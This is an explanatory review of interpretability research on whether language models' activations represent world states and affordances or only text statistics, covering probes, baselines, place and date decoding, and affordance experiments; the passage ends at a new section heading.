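# Do language models' internal representations track what an environment allows, or only the statistics of their input?

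## What is the question, and how do researchers look inside a model?

Language models are programs that predict how a text continues. The ones behind today's chatbots were trained on enormous amounts of writing, and people now also use them as agents that run commands, play games or steer robots. An agent does better if it tracks what its surroundings allow, such as whether a door is locked or a key is within reach. Since about 2021, researchers have recovered such facts from the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They disagree about whether these numbers represent the situation itself, or at least the part of it that matters for acting, or only reflect patterns in the wording that happen to line up with the facts.

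### What a language model computes

Before a model processes a text, a preliminary step cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of the city name Leiden, which one common scheme splits into "Lei" and "den". Each token becomes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, a layer does two jobs. It mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), and it then processes each vector separately. A layer adds its result to the vector it received:

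h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes. In the earliest layers, the vector for "key" reflects little more than the word and its position. In later layers, it can reflect information about the key from earlier in the text. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. In most studies, researchers examine the vector for one token after one layer.

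After the last layer, the model turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. During pretraining, the long initial phase of learning, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for up to trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the texts with the locations of keys. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as questions with good answers or transcripts of one particular game. Some researchers fine-tune a model on an environment before they examine it, so what they find may come from the fine-tuning and not from pretraining.

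### Where the dispute came from

Nothing in this procedure refers to a world outside the text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued on such grounds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, investigated experimentally whether language models succeed entirely because they capture which words tend to occur together, or whether they also represent the world that the words describe.

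Li and colleagues give the example of a room with a chest that contains only an old key. The next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so, and a continuation in which you take an apple out of it would make no sense. Keeping track of that unstated fact would therefore help a program predict the text. Li and colleagues reported that they could read such facts from the activations of two models, and that editing the activations changed what the models wrote. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later work traced most of the accuracy Li and colleagues found in 2021 to trivial cases.

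### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, a researcher runs the language model on many texts for which a fact is known, such as whether a key is in a red or a blue box, and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the fact from the recorded numbers, and tests it on new texts. The language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the probe predicts "blue".

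Researchers limit the probe to a weighted sum because a more powerful probe could work out the answer itself, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the text, a sufficiently powerful probe could unpack it and work out the key's location, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done so. A weighted sum is usually too weak to do this, but it can still mislead. If some simple feature of the wording goes along with the right answer, and the activations hold that feature, a weighted sum will find it.

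Even when researchers find information in a model's activations, they still have to show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments you might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Drawing on mainstream philosophical theories, they set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. An ordinary probe provides evidence only about the first condition.

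Interventions address the influence on behaviour. A researcher changes the activations during processing and checks whether the output changes as it should. Millière and Buckner describe a common version, activation patching, with the prompt "The capital of France is". The model predicts "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations from this run. The same prompt about Germany yields "Berlin". The researcher then runs the German prompt again, but replaces one piece of the activations with its stored French counterpart. If the model now predicts "Paris", that piece carried information on which the answer depends. Van Duijn and colleagues give a score for such experiments, which for this example is

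effect = (p_patched − p_Germany) / (p_France − p_Germany)

where each p is the probability of "Paris" in the run concerned. A score near 1 means that the patch brought back the original answer almost completely, and 0 means that it did nothing.

Patching gives better evidence than a probe alone, but it doesn't show what the information is about, because a patch carries over everything stored at that place in the network. If the model answers questions about the key by looking up which box came last in the text, patching in a different "last box" will change the answer just as patching in a different location would.

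### Three accounts and one key

An affordance is something that a situation lets a particular agent do. For example, a high shelf affords reaching to an adult but not to a toddler. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word to describe animals and their surroundings. An action-relevant property is any property of the environment that affects which actions are possible or best, such as whether a door is locked. The door's colour usually isn't action-relevant.

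There are broadly three accounts of what a successful probe has found. On the input-statistics account, the activations hold regularities of the text itself, such as which words occurred, in what order, and which words usually appear with them. On the full-state account, they hold the environment state, meaning all the facts that describe the situation at that moment. On the action-relevant account, they hold only the part of the state that bears on what to do.

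The following story illustrates the difference. *A red box and a blue box stand at opposite ends of a room. You are beside the blue box. The red box holds a key and a coin. Anna moves the key from the red box to the blue box.* Each account corresponds to one variable: the box named last, the location of everything (including you), and whether you can grab the key now.

| Version of the story | Box named last | Location of everything | Can you grab the key now? |
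|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blue | key blue, coin red, you at blue | yes |
| Mirrored: key and coin start in the blue box, and Anna moves the key "from the blue box to the red box" | red | key red, coin blue, you at blue | no |
| Original, with the boxes named in reverse order: "into the blue box from the red box" | red | key blue, coin red, you at blue | yes |
| Mirrored, but you are beside the red box | red | key red, coin blue, you at red | yes |
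| Original, but the coin starts in the blue box | blue | key blue, coin blue, you at blue | yes |

The original and mirrored stories resemble typical text, since English usually puts the destination last. In a dataset of only these two kinds of story, all the variables are perfectly correlated. Whenever the last box mentioned is blue, the key is in the blue box and you can grab it. A probe for any of these facts would get a perfect score, whichever of them the activations represent.

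Reversing the order of the boxes means that the box named last no longer holds the key. If the activations hold only the box named last, a probe trained on ordinary stories to find the key will be wrong on every reversed story. But that result wouldn't prove that the activations hold only the last box. In the ordinary stories the key was always in the box named last, so the probe may have learned to read the last box even if the activations also hold the key's location. A better design trains the probe on equal numbers of stories in each word order. Choosing the last box is then right half the time, the same as chance, so any higher score needs another explanation.

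Other changes can separate the full state from its action-relevant part. Moving you to the red box changes whether you can grab the key but leaves the key where it was in the mirrored story. Moving the coin changes the state but not whether you can grab the key. On the full-state account, a probe should be able to find the coin's location in the activations, but on the action-relevant account there's no reason to expect it there unless a later action will need it. The full state also determines whether you can grab the key, so reading "can grab" from the activations never counts against the full-state account.

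A linear probe for "within reach" can still be informative. You can grab the key when you and the key are in the same box. Suppose the activations stored only the two locations, as separate numbers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, and no weighted sum of two such numbers can test whether they match. The probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if all four are equally common. A clearly higher score on such a balanced set of texts would suggest that the model had already combined the two locations into something closer to "within reach".

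The same problem occurs in real test sets. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a task in which a model must give the contents of boxes after a series of changes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses seven boxes and up to twelve changes, and splits the results by how many changes affected the box in question. If no changes affected the box, copying the opening description gives the right answer, so a high average score could come largely from copying.

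### Everything is a function of the input

Someone can still defend the input-statistics account after the reversed story. The rule "the key is in the box named last" fails there, but the rule "the key is in the box that follows *to* or *into*" works. Adding the sentence "Then she puts it back" breaks the second rule too, but they can write a longer one. A rule extended until it gave the right answer for every text would be a procedure for tracking the key, and it's hard to see what the two sides would still disagree about.

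So "statistics or world?" can't mean "from the text or from somewhere else?". A model that receives only text computes everything from that text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the point into a theorem. They measure what activations R reveal about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A fixed procedure computes R from the sentence S, and processing cannot create information, so I(T; R) can never exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, which they consider a mild assumption, then the activations for the whole sentence contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. Whether the key's location is "in" the activations is then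 a trivial question. If the text settles it, it's there, and it was there in the raw text too.

The information can, however, be easier or harder to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers study this ease of extraction but did not define it. The follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), measures what an observer can learn from a limited amount of data. By that measure, processing can make more information available, which fits the intuition that a model does useful work when it turns a story into a location. It therefore makes sense to ask which function of the text the activations make easy to use, and which function the model's output depends on. High probe accuracy does not answer this question. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this argument about studies that decoded places and dates from language models, but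 allows that the models may have some internal model of the world.

### Why the answer matters

Functions that give the same outputs on familiar texts can give different outputs on unfamiliar ones, and people who rely on a model would like to know in advance where this will happen. Mitchell contrasts a compact model of a situation with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that together give mostly correct answers but become unreliable when the situation is new enough.

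In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models process instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" in the boxes task. They found a rule of this kind in CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023: the instruction marks the jar as gone altogether, not just gone from Box 2. This shortcut always gives the right result in the standard dataset, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues then wrote texts where they predicted it would fail. In one set, a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out of its answer in 84% of cases, and the larger and newer Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. In another set, someone removes an object and then puts it into a different box. CodeLlama-13B still omitted the object 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did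 so only 1% of the time, so a shortcut that explains one model's mistakes may not explain another's.

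## How much can be decoded from the statistics of the text alone?

The input-statistics account is easiest to test on facts that stay the same in every text, such as where a city lies. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and smaller sets such as places in New York City. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the activations at the name's last token to predict the place's latitude and longitude, or the person's year of death.

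They scored the probes with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On names left out of the probe's training, the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn more coherent representations of the real world, rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

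Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the objection that the activations might contain only a label for the country each place is in. From the training examples, a linear probe could learn to attach France's latitude to the French label, and it would then put every French place in the middle of France. It would score well, but the coordinates would come from the probe's training data rather than from the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes, each with one country left out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this error was 7% normally and 16% for countries the probe had never seen, where chance is 50%. The probes tended to get the direction of the unseen country right but not its position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence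 for a map, because labels for larger or overlapping regions could produce the same result.

### The same map without a language model

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz of Florida Atlantic University repeated the analysis with static word embeddings. An algorithm such as GloVe makes these by processing billions of words of text and giving each word a vector, which is a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, and used the same data, training and test split, and type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark.

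These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. That is much worse than Llama-2, but still a good deal for a method that ignores word order and never processes the name in context. Some of the clues are indirect but easy to recognise. The names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while names from further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and names from further south are closer to "dengue".

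Most of the variation in the data lies between countries and between centuries. Guessing the average position of the places in each country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century of each death gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. To test for information about position within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated what was left. A probe that decoded only the country would get a correlation of 0.

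Averaged word vectors are also at a disadvantage because the vector for "Washington" mixes the city, the state and the president. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked with. The table compares results only for names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. Pythia-2.8B is an open language model trained on much less text than Llama-2, and Llama-2-7B is the smallest Llama-2 model.

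| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
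| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2-7B's on years of death. Barenholtz treats this as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once you know which place or person a name refers to. The comparison favors the article vectors, though, because a language model has to infer from the name which entity is meant, while the article vectors are given the entity. They also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the places too. The language models are still clearly more precise. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fall within 758 km of the right place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

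The correlations within countries look poor for every representation, and Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country. But another of the paper's results suggests that these correlations understate what the activations contain. An ordinary probe is trained to reduce its total error, and nearly all of that error comes from differences between countries, so using finer information reduces it very little. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the remainder. On the larger set of names that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B's correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the GloVe vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model has a fair amount of information about where places lie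 within a country. Most of it is not a linear function of averaged word vectors, though a richer record of word associations might still account for it.

The test within centuries is less informative. No representation had a correlation above 0.14, but even the best probe had a median error of 84 years, so it could hardly have ordered deaths within one century.

Barenholtz also left out entire continents. Every representation then predicted the missing continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing the average would have, with an R² between −0.22 and −0.94 for the word vectors and the language models. With the Americas left out, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees, most of the way to the opposite side of the globe. The language models did somewhat better on unseen time periods, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, against −0.11 for GloVe.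 The continent results are consistent with the earlier test on single countries, because a missing country, unlike a missing continent, usually has neighbours in the training data.

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in the activations of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from matched control sentences. Averaged word vectors separated them with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models. The AUC is the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so guessing would give 0.5. The word vectors were poor at separating pain from intense positive experiences, while the models could separate the two.

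Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion. On similar stories about twelve emotions, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% for a random guess. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention that he faces arrest, that he has lost his job and that his wife has left him. Banning the key word is a common precaution in such studies, but these results show that it doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

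### Why word associations look like maps

It may seem odd that counting neighbouring words should produce geography at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. They start from the assumption that how often two places or dates appear together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between them:

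P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i) is how often word i occurs, P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and C is a function of distance. In Wikipedia text, this relation describes months and years well, with C falling off roughly exponentially.

A small invented example with the four seasons shows how a shape comes out of this. A word embedding algorithm looks for vectors whose dot products match how strongly the words are associated. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching numbers of two vectors and add up the results.) Suppose the association is 1.0 between a season and itself, 0.4 between neighbouring seasons and 0.1 between opposite ones. Subtracting the average of 0.475 leaves 0.525, −0.075 and −0.375. If each season gets only two numbers, one best solution is:

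- winter (0.67, 0)
- spring (0, 0.67)
- summer (−0.67, 0)
- autumn (0, −0.67)

The dot products are then 0.45, 0 and −0.45, the closest match possible with two numbers per word. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the algorithm's only input was the associations between words.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. Along each main direction of the embedding, a word's coordinate varies as a wave over the underlying quantity, such as the year, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitude. Months form a circle, years form an open curve with ripples, and places form a curved sheet. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude. They found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

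The theory suggests another explanation for the failures on unseen continents. A sum of waves that approximates a straight line over one part of a map may not stay straight beyond it. A linear probe could then fail on an unseen continent even if the activations contained a complete map, so this test is better at confirming a map than at ruling one out.

In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues erased every association between one month and another from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle, because many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. To explain this, they model the time of year t as a hidden variable that makes each word more or less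 likely:

P(i at time t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the time of year most typical of word i, and g is largest when t is close to tᵢ. Averaged over the year, this yields associations that depend only on how far apart two words' typical times are, which is what the theory assumed at the start.

Word associations in this model mirror the calendar because the time of year affects what people write about. A system that captures these statistics accurately therefore also captures something about the year, so tracking the statistics and tracking the world are not exclusive alternatives. The same is true of geography, and plausibly of what people do with objects, since researchers have also used word embeddings to find which actions objects allow. The statistics do differ from the world where people write more about some things than others. For example, the curve of historical years in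 the embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which have a great many Wikipedia articles, even though those years were the same length as others.

The proofs apply to word embeddings, in which each word has one vector. The theory doesn't yet cover how language models adjust to context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

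### Control tasks and conditional probing

Since high scores can come from several sources, researchers have looked for ways to separate them. One worry is that the probe itself learns the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison they made a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. They defined

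selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is hardly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising the control task, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

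Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks give each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language and leaves a rather trivial task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity. Control tasks also don't address the problem that Barenholtz found. No probe can predict random coordinates for names it has never seen, so a probe that reads word vectors would pass the control task while using only word associations.

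A more direct remedy is to compare the activations with a baseline, as Barenholtz did. Simply subtracting one score from the other can be unfair to the activations, however. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe activations that contain only the parts of speech that the word alone leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in this sentence. Such cases are fairly rare, so these activations would score lower than the word alone, even though they contain just what the word lacks. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline:

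gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline)

By simple subtraction, ELMo's second layer had 0.16 bits of information about part of speech beyond the baseline, compared with 0.20 for the first. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.20 and 0.22, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself already provides. The choice of method matters little for places and dates. When Barenholtz added GloVe vectors to the activations of Llama-2-7B or Pythia, R² rose by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly everything useful in those vectors.

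### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a gain over a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a stated set of simple input features allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

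U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 when it does as well as possible with that input.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to carry out meta-analyses, which combine several studies of one effect. For each study, the model receives an estimate of the effect and the variance of its measurement noise. The true effect also varies from study to study, and the model isn't told by how much. It can infer this spread only from how widely the estimates scatter. The spread matters because the correct weight for a study is

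weight = 1 / (noise variance + spread)

Garg trained probes to predict the logarithm of the total weight. The two reference points were a floor, which uses only the noise variances, and a ceiling, which also uses the estimates. Garg could compute both exactly because the data were generated from known formulas. Garg then switched to data in which measurement noise was the larger source of uncertainty.

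| Data | Floor | Probe score (R²) | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 |
| Noisier | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data because the noisier estimates revealed less about the spread, and no method could have scored above 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of what was available in both cases, so the drop doesn't show that the model's representation broke down. Conditional probing would have missed this, because its gain with a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31. A steady U doesn't mean that the model coped well overall, though. The largest model's prediction error was about the same as that of an estimator given the true spread on familiar data, but about twice as large on unfamiliar data.

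Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. If the noise were so large that the spread hardly affected the weights, the noise variances alone would predict the total weight almost perfectly. The floor would then be close to the ceiling, and a probe could score 0.95 without providing evidence that the model had inferred the spread.

For published studies of language models, the ceiling is usually unknown. A city's location can't be worked out from its name without knowledge of the world, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. For Gurnee and Tegmark's places, Garg computed the floor using only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. This gave an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide, about as good as averaged word vectors. The Llama-2 probes still recovered 70% to 77% of the gap between that floor and 1. For New York City, where many names contain a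 borough or a number that indicates the location, the floor was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score of 0.36 lies inside that interval, so it isn't evidence that the model has a map of the city.

The value of U depends heavily on the chosen floor. In the table of places above, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.89. With a ceiling of 1 and averaged GloVe vectors as the floor, U is (0.89 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.79. With the article vectors as the floor, it is (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.48. Both values are correct, but they measure improvement over different floors. Garg therefore recommends that researchers choose the comparison before they look at the probe scores. When no single floor is the obvious choice, Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich ones, as in Garg's reanalysis of a model trained on the board game Othello.

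### What a high floor does and doesn't show

A high floor doesn't show that the model lacks the property in question. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat during a conversation, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg found that a classifier that saw only short sequences of words and characters reached 92% to 98%. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with given attributes, so the wording reveals the attributes by design. A probe would score high on these conversations whether the model estimates its user's age and adjusts its answers accordingly or merely retains the words. The probe's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence for either. To tell which is true, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

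Testing probes on a different kind of statement from the one they were trained on can sometimes lower the floor, the accuracy achievable from wording alone. Marks and Tegmark had reported that models represent whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicted the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence. But wording learned from number comparisons predicted whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly with only 49% accuracy, which is chance. The probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on number comparisons classified 97% of the translations correctly, so they were using something other than the wording of the number comparisons.

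A score far above the floor doesn't establish a world model either, because a floor covers only the features that someone thought to include. Barenholtz makes this point about static embeddings, which are a weak model of word associations. Language models could outperform them by recording associations better or by doing something different in kind, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

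Interventions can provide evidence that a model uses the information decoded from it, which a baseline built from text statistics cannot. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron at various values and had the model complete sentences stating that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed with the value. This suggests that the neuron affects the dates the model gives, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at them, because the model could use a date inferred from word associations just as well.

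Places and dates also suit static vectors unusually well, because the right answer never depends on what happens in the text. In the earlier story, Anna moves the key to the blue box while you stand beside that box. One variant mirrors everything, including your position, so the key ends up in the red box. Both versions contain the same words the same number of times, so their averaged word vectors are identical and the key's location cannot be decoded from them. But if you stay beside the blue box while the rest is mirrored, "blue" occurs four times instead of three, and a probe could find the key from that count alone. For texts in which things change, researchers therefore need a baseline built from features such as word counts and the last box named, and how well that baseline performs depends on how they wrote the stories.

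## Do language models know which actions objects allow?

Word associations also contain a lot of information about what people do with objects. *What can you do with a rock?* (Fulda, Ricks and colleagues, 2017) used them to help a program play text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox" and the game describes the result. A program that tries every verb on every noun wastes nearly all its time on commands like "enumerate rock", so the researchers wanted to limit it to actions that the object allows.

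They began with static word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and 15 example pairs, such as "drink water", "ride horse" and "open door". From these they computed one vector:

a = average of (verb vector − noun vector)

To find actions for a new noun, they added the vector a to the noun's vector and looked up the nearest verbs. For "sword", these included "vanquish", "duel", "unsheathe" and "wield". For "horse", they were "gallop", "ride", "race", "horse" and "outrun". The difference between the vectors for "forest" and "tree" gave another direction, which roughly separated things that a person can pick up from large or abstract things. The difference between the vectors for "big" and "small" was useless for this.

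Fulda and colleagues tried the method on 50 games. A program that chose from the 1,000 most common verbs scored points in 12 of them, and programs that used the word vectors to filter verbs or nouns scored in 16. The best result in any game rose from 4.45% of the maximum score to 31.45% with both filters.

Not all the verbs in these lists are affordances, though. Some are only associated with the object. "Gallop", for example, is something a horse does, not something a rider does to it. For "apple", the top verbs included "package", "sync" and "reboot" but not "eat", because Wikipedia covers the company more than the fruit. Fulda and colleagues also looked for actions that seem reasonable, which is narrower than actions that are possible. They didn't want the program to try eating a pencil, for example, although that is possible. For ordinary uses, the verbs associated with an object mostly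 match the actions it allows, so a language model that can identify riding as something you can do with a horse may only have learned that the words go together. Uses that work but that people rarely write about are more informative.

### Unusual uses that work

*Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) describes a test based on such uses. In one of its 18 scenarios, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and needs to cover his face, but he can't afford a scarf. He buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask instead, depending on the version. The newspaper is unusual but could work, the matchbook could not, and the ski mask is the obvious choice.

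Glenberg and Robertson tested Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a statistical model that is an early kind of word embedding and represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors. LSA measures how related two words or sentences are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 0 for unrelated words and 1 for vectors that point the same way. They wrote the scenarios so that the workable and unworkable versions had nearly equal cosines, then asked 24 students to rate how sensible each sentence was, from 1 ("virtual nonsense") to 7. The ratings below come from the students who judged sensibility before anything else.

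| Version | Example | Cosine with the opening sentences | Cosine between key words (such as "face" and "newspaper") | Sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | ski mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The students easily distinguished the versions that LSA could not. Among sentences of the same kind, LSA's scores did not correlate significantly with the sensibility ratings, while ratings of how easily people could imagine the scene correlated with them at 0.90 to 0.96. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people work out which actions the objects allow and check whether those actions fit together. They argued that theories like LSA cannot, in principle, capture the meaning of new situations, because they relate words only to other words.

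They considered the objection that people might simply have learned that newspapers make passable scarves. They replied that they had rarely or never come across the uses they invented, and that the low cosines indicate that the key words seldom appear in similar contexts. This makes it unlikely that people remembered the specific uses. But people may still have relied on general facts that texts also mention, such as that newspapers are large and flexible.

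A second experiment dealt with the possibility that some objects sound sillier than others. In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party and gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off either the floor tile or the ceiling tile. In another version, she can't reach the ceiling, so she pokes her broom into the air to get gum off one tile or the other. Each tile makes sense in one situation but not the other, so a fixed list of what each object allows isn't enough to get both right. Glenberg and Robertson report that people easily told sensible from nonsensical situations in all their experiments.

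These results are evidence against LSA, but they don't establish a limit on what a system can learn from text. Glenberg and Robertson chose sentences that LSA would score equally, so LSA was bound to fail. A better model of the same texts might distinguish sentences that LSA can't. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) points out that one model that learned from text and passed the test would undermine the general claim that such models can't.

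Jones and colleagues reran the 18 scenarios, slightly reworded, on three language models: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. Their main measure was surprisal, which is higher for words that the model considers less likely:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. GPT-3 gave significantly higher surprisal to unworkable objects like the glasses than to workable ones like the shirt, but BERT and RoBERTa did not. GPT-3's surprisal did not differ significantly between objects like the shirt and objects like the towel, although LSA relates towels more closely to drying. This is some evidence that GPT-3 wasn't just giving lower surprisal to related words, but with only 18 scenarios the study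 could easily have missed a real difference.

Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 people, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in the ratings of workable and unworkable uses, and whether the use was workable explained 34%. Workability still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for surprisal. They concluded that affordances influence human judgments in ways that these models don't capture.

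That conclusion depends on surprisal being a good measure of what the model knows. Using a shirt as a towel is sensible but not very predictable, since Erik could also have used a sock, a napkin or some leaves. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its score is now mainly of historical interest, but its partial success in 2022 already contradicted the claim that text cannot provide this kind of information at all.

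Newer models may have an unfair advantage on these sentences because their training data could include them. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises Glenberg and Jones's talk on this work, using the example of fanning flames with a map or a rock. An audience member worried that GPT-3 had been trained on the original examples, and Jones replied that there was no way to know. Glenberg and Robertson had put their scenarios on a public website, so a convincing test of a current model would need new scenarios.

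### Asking models directly

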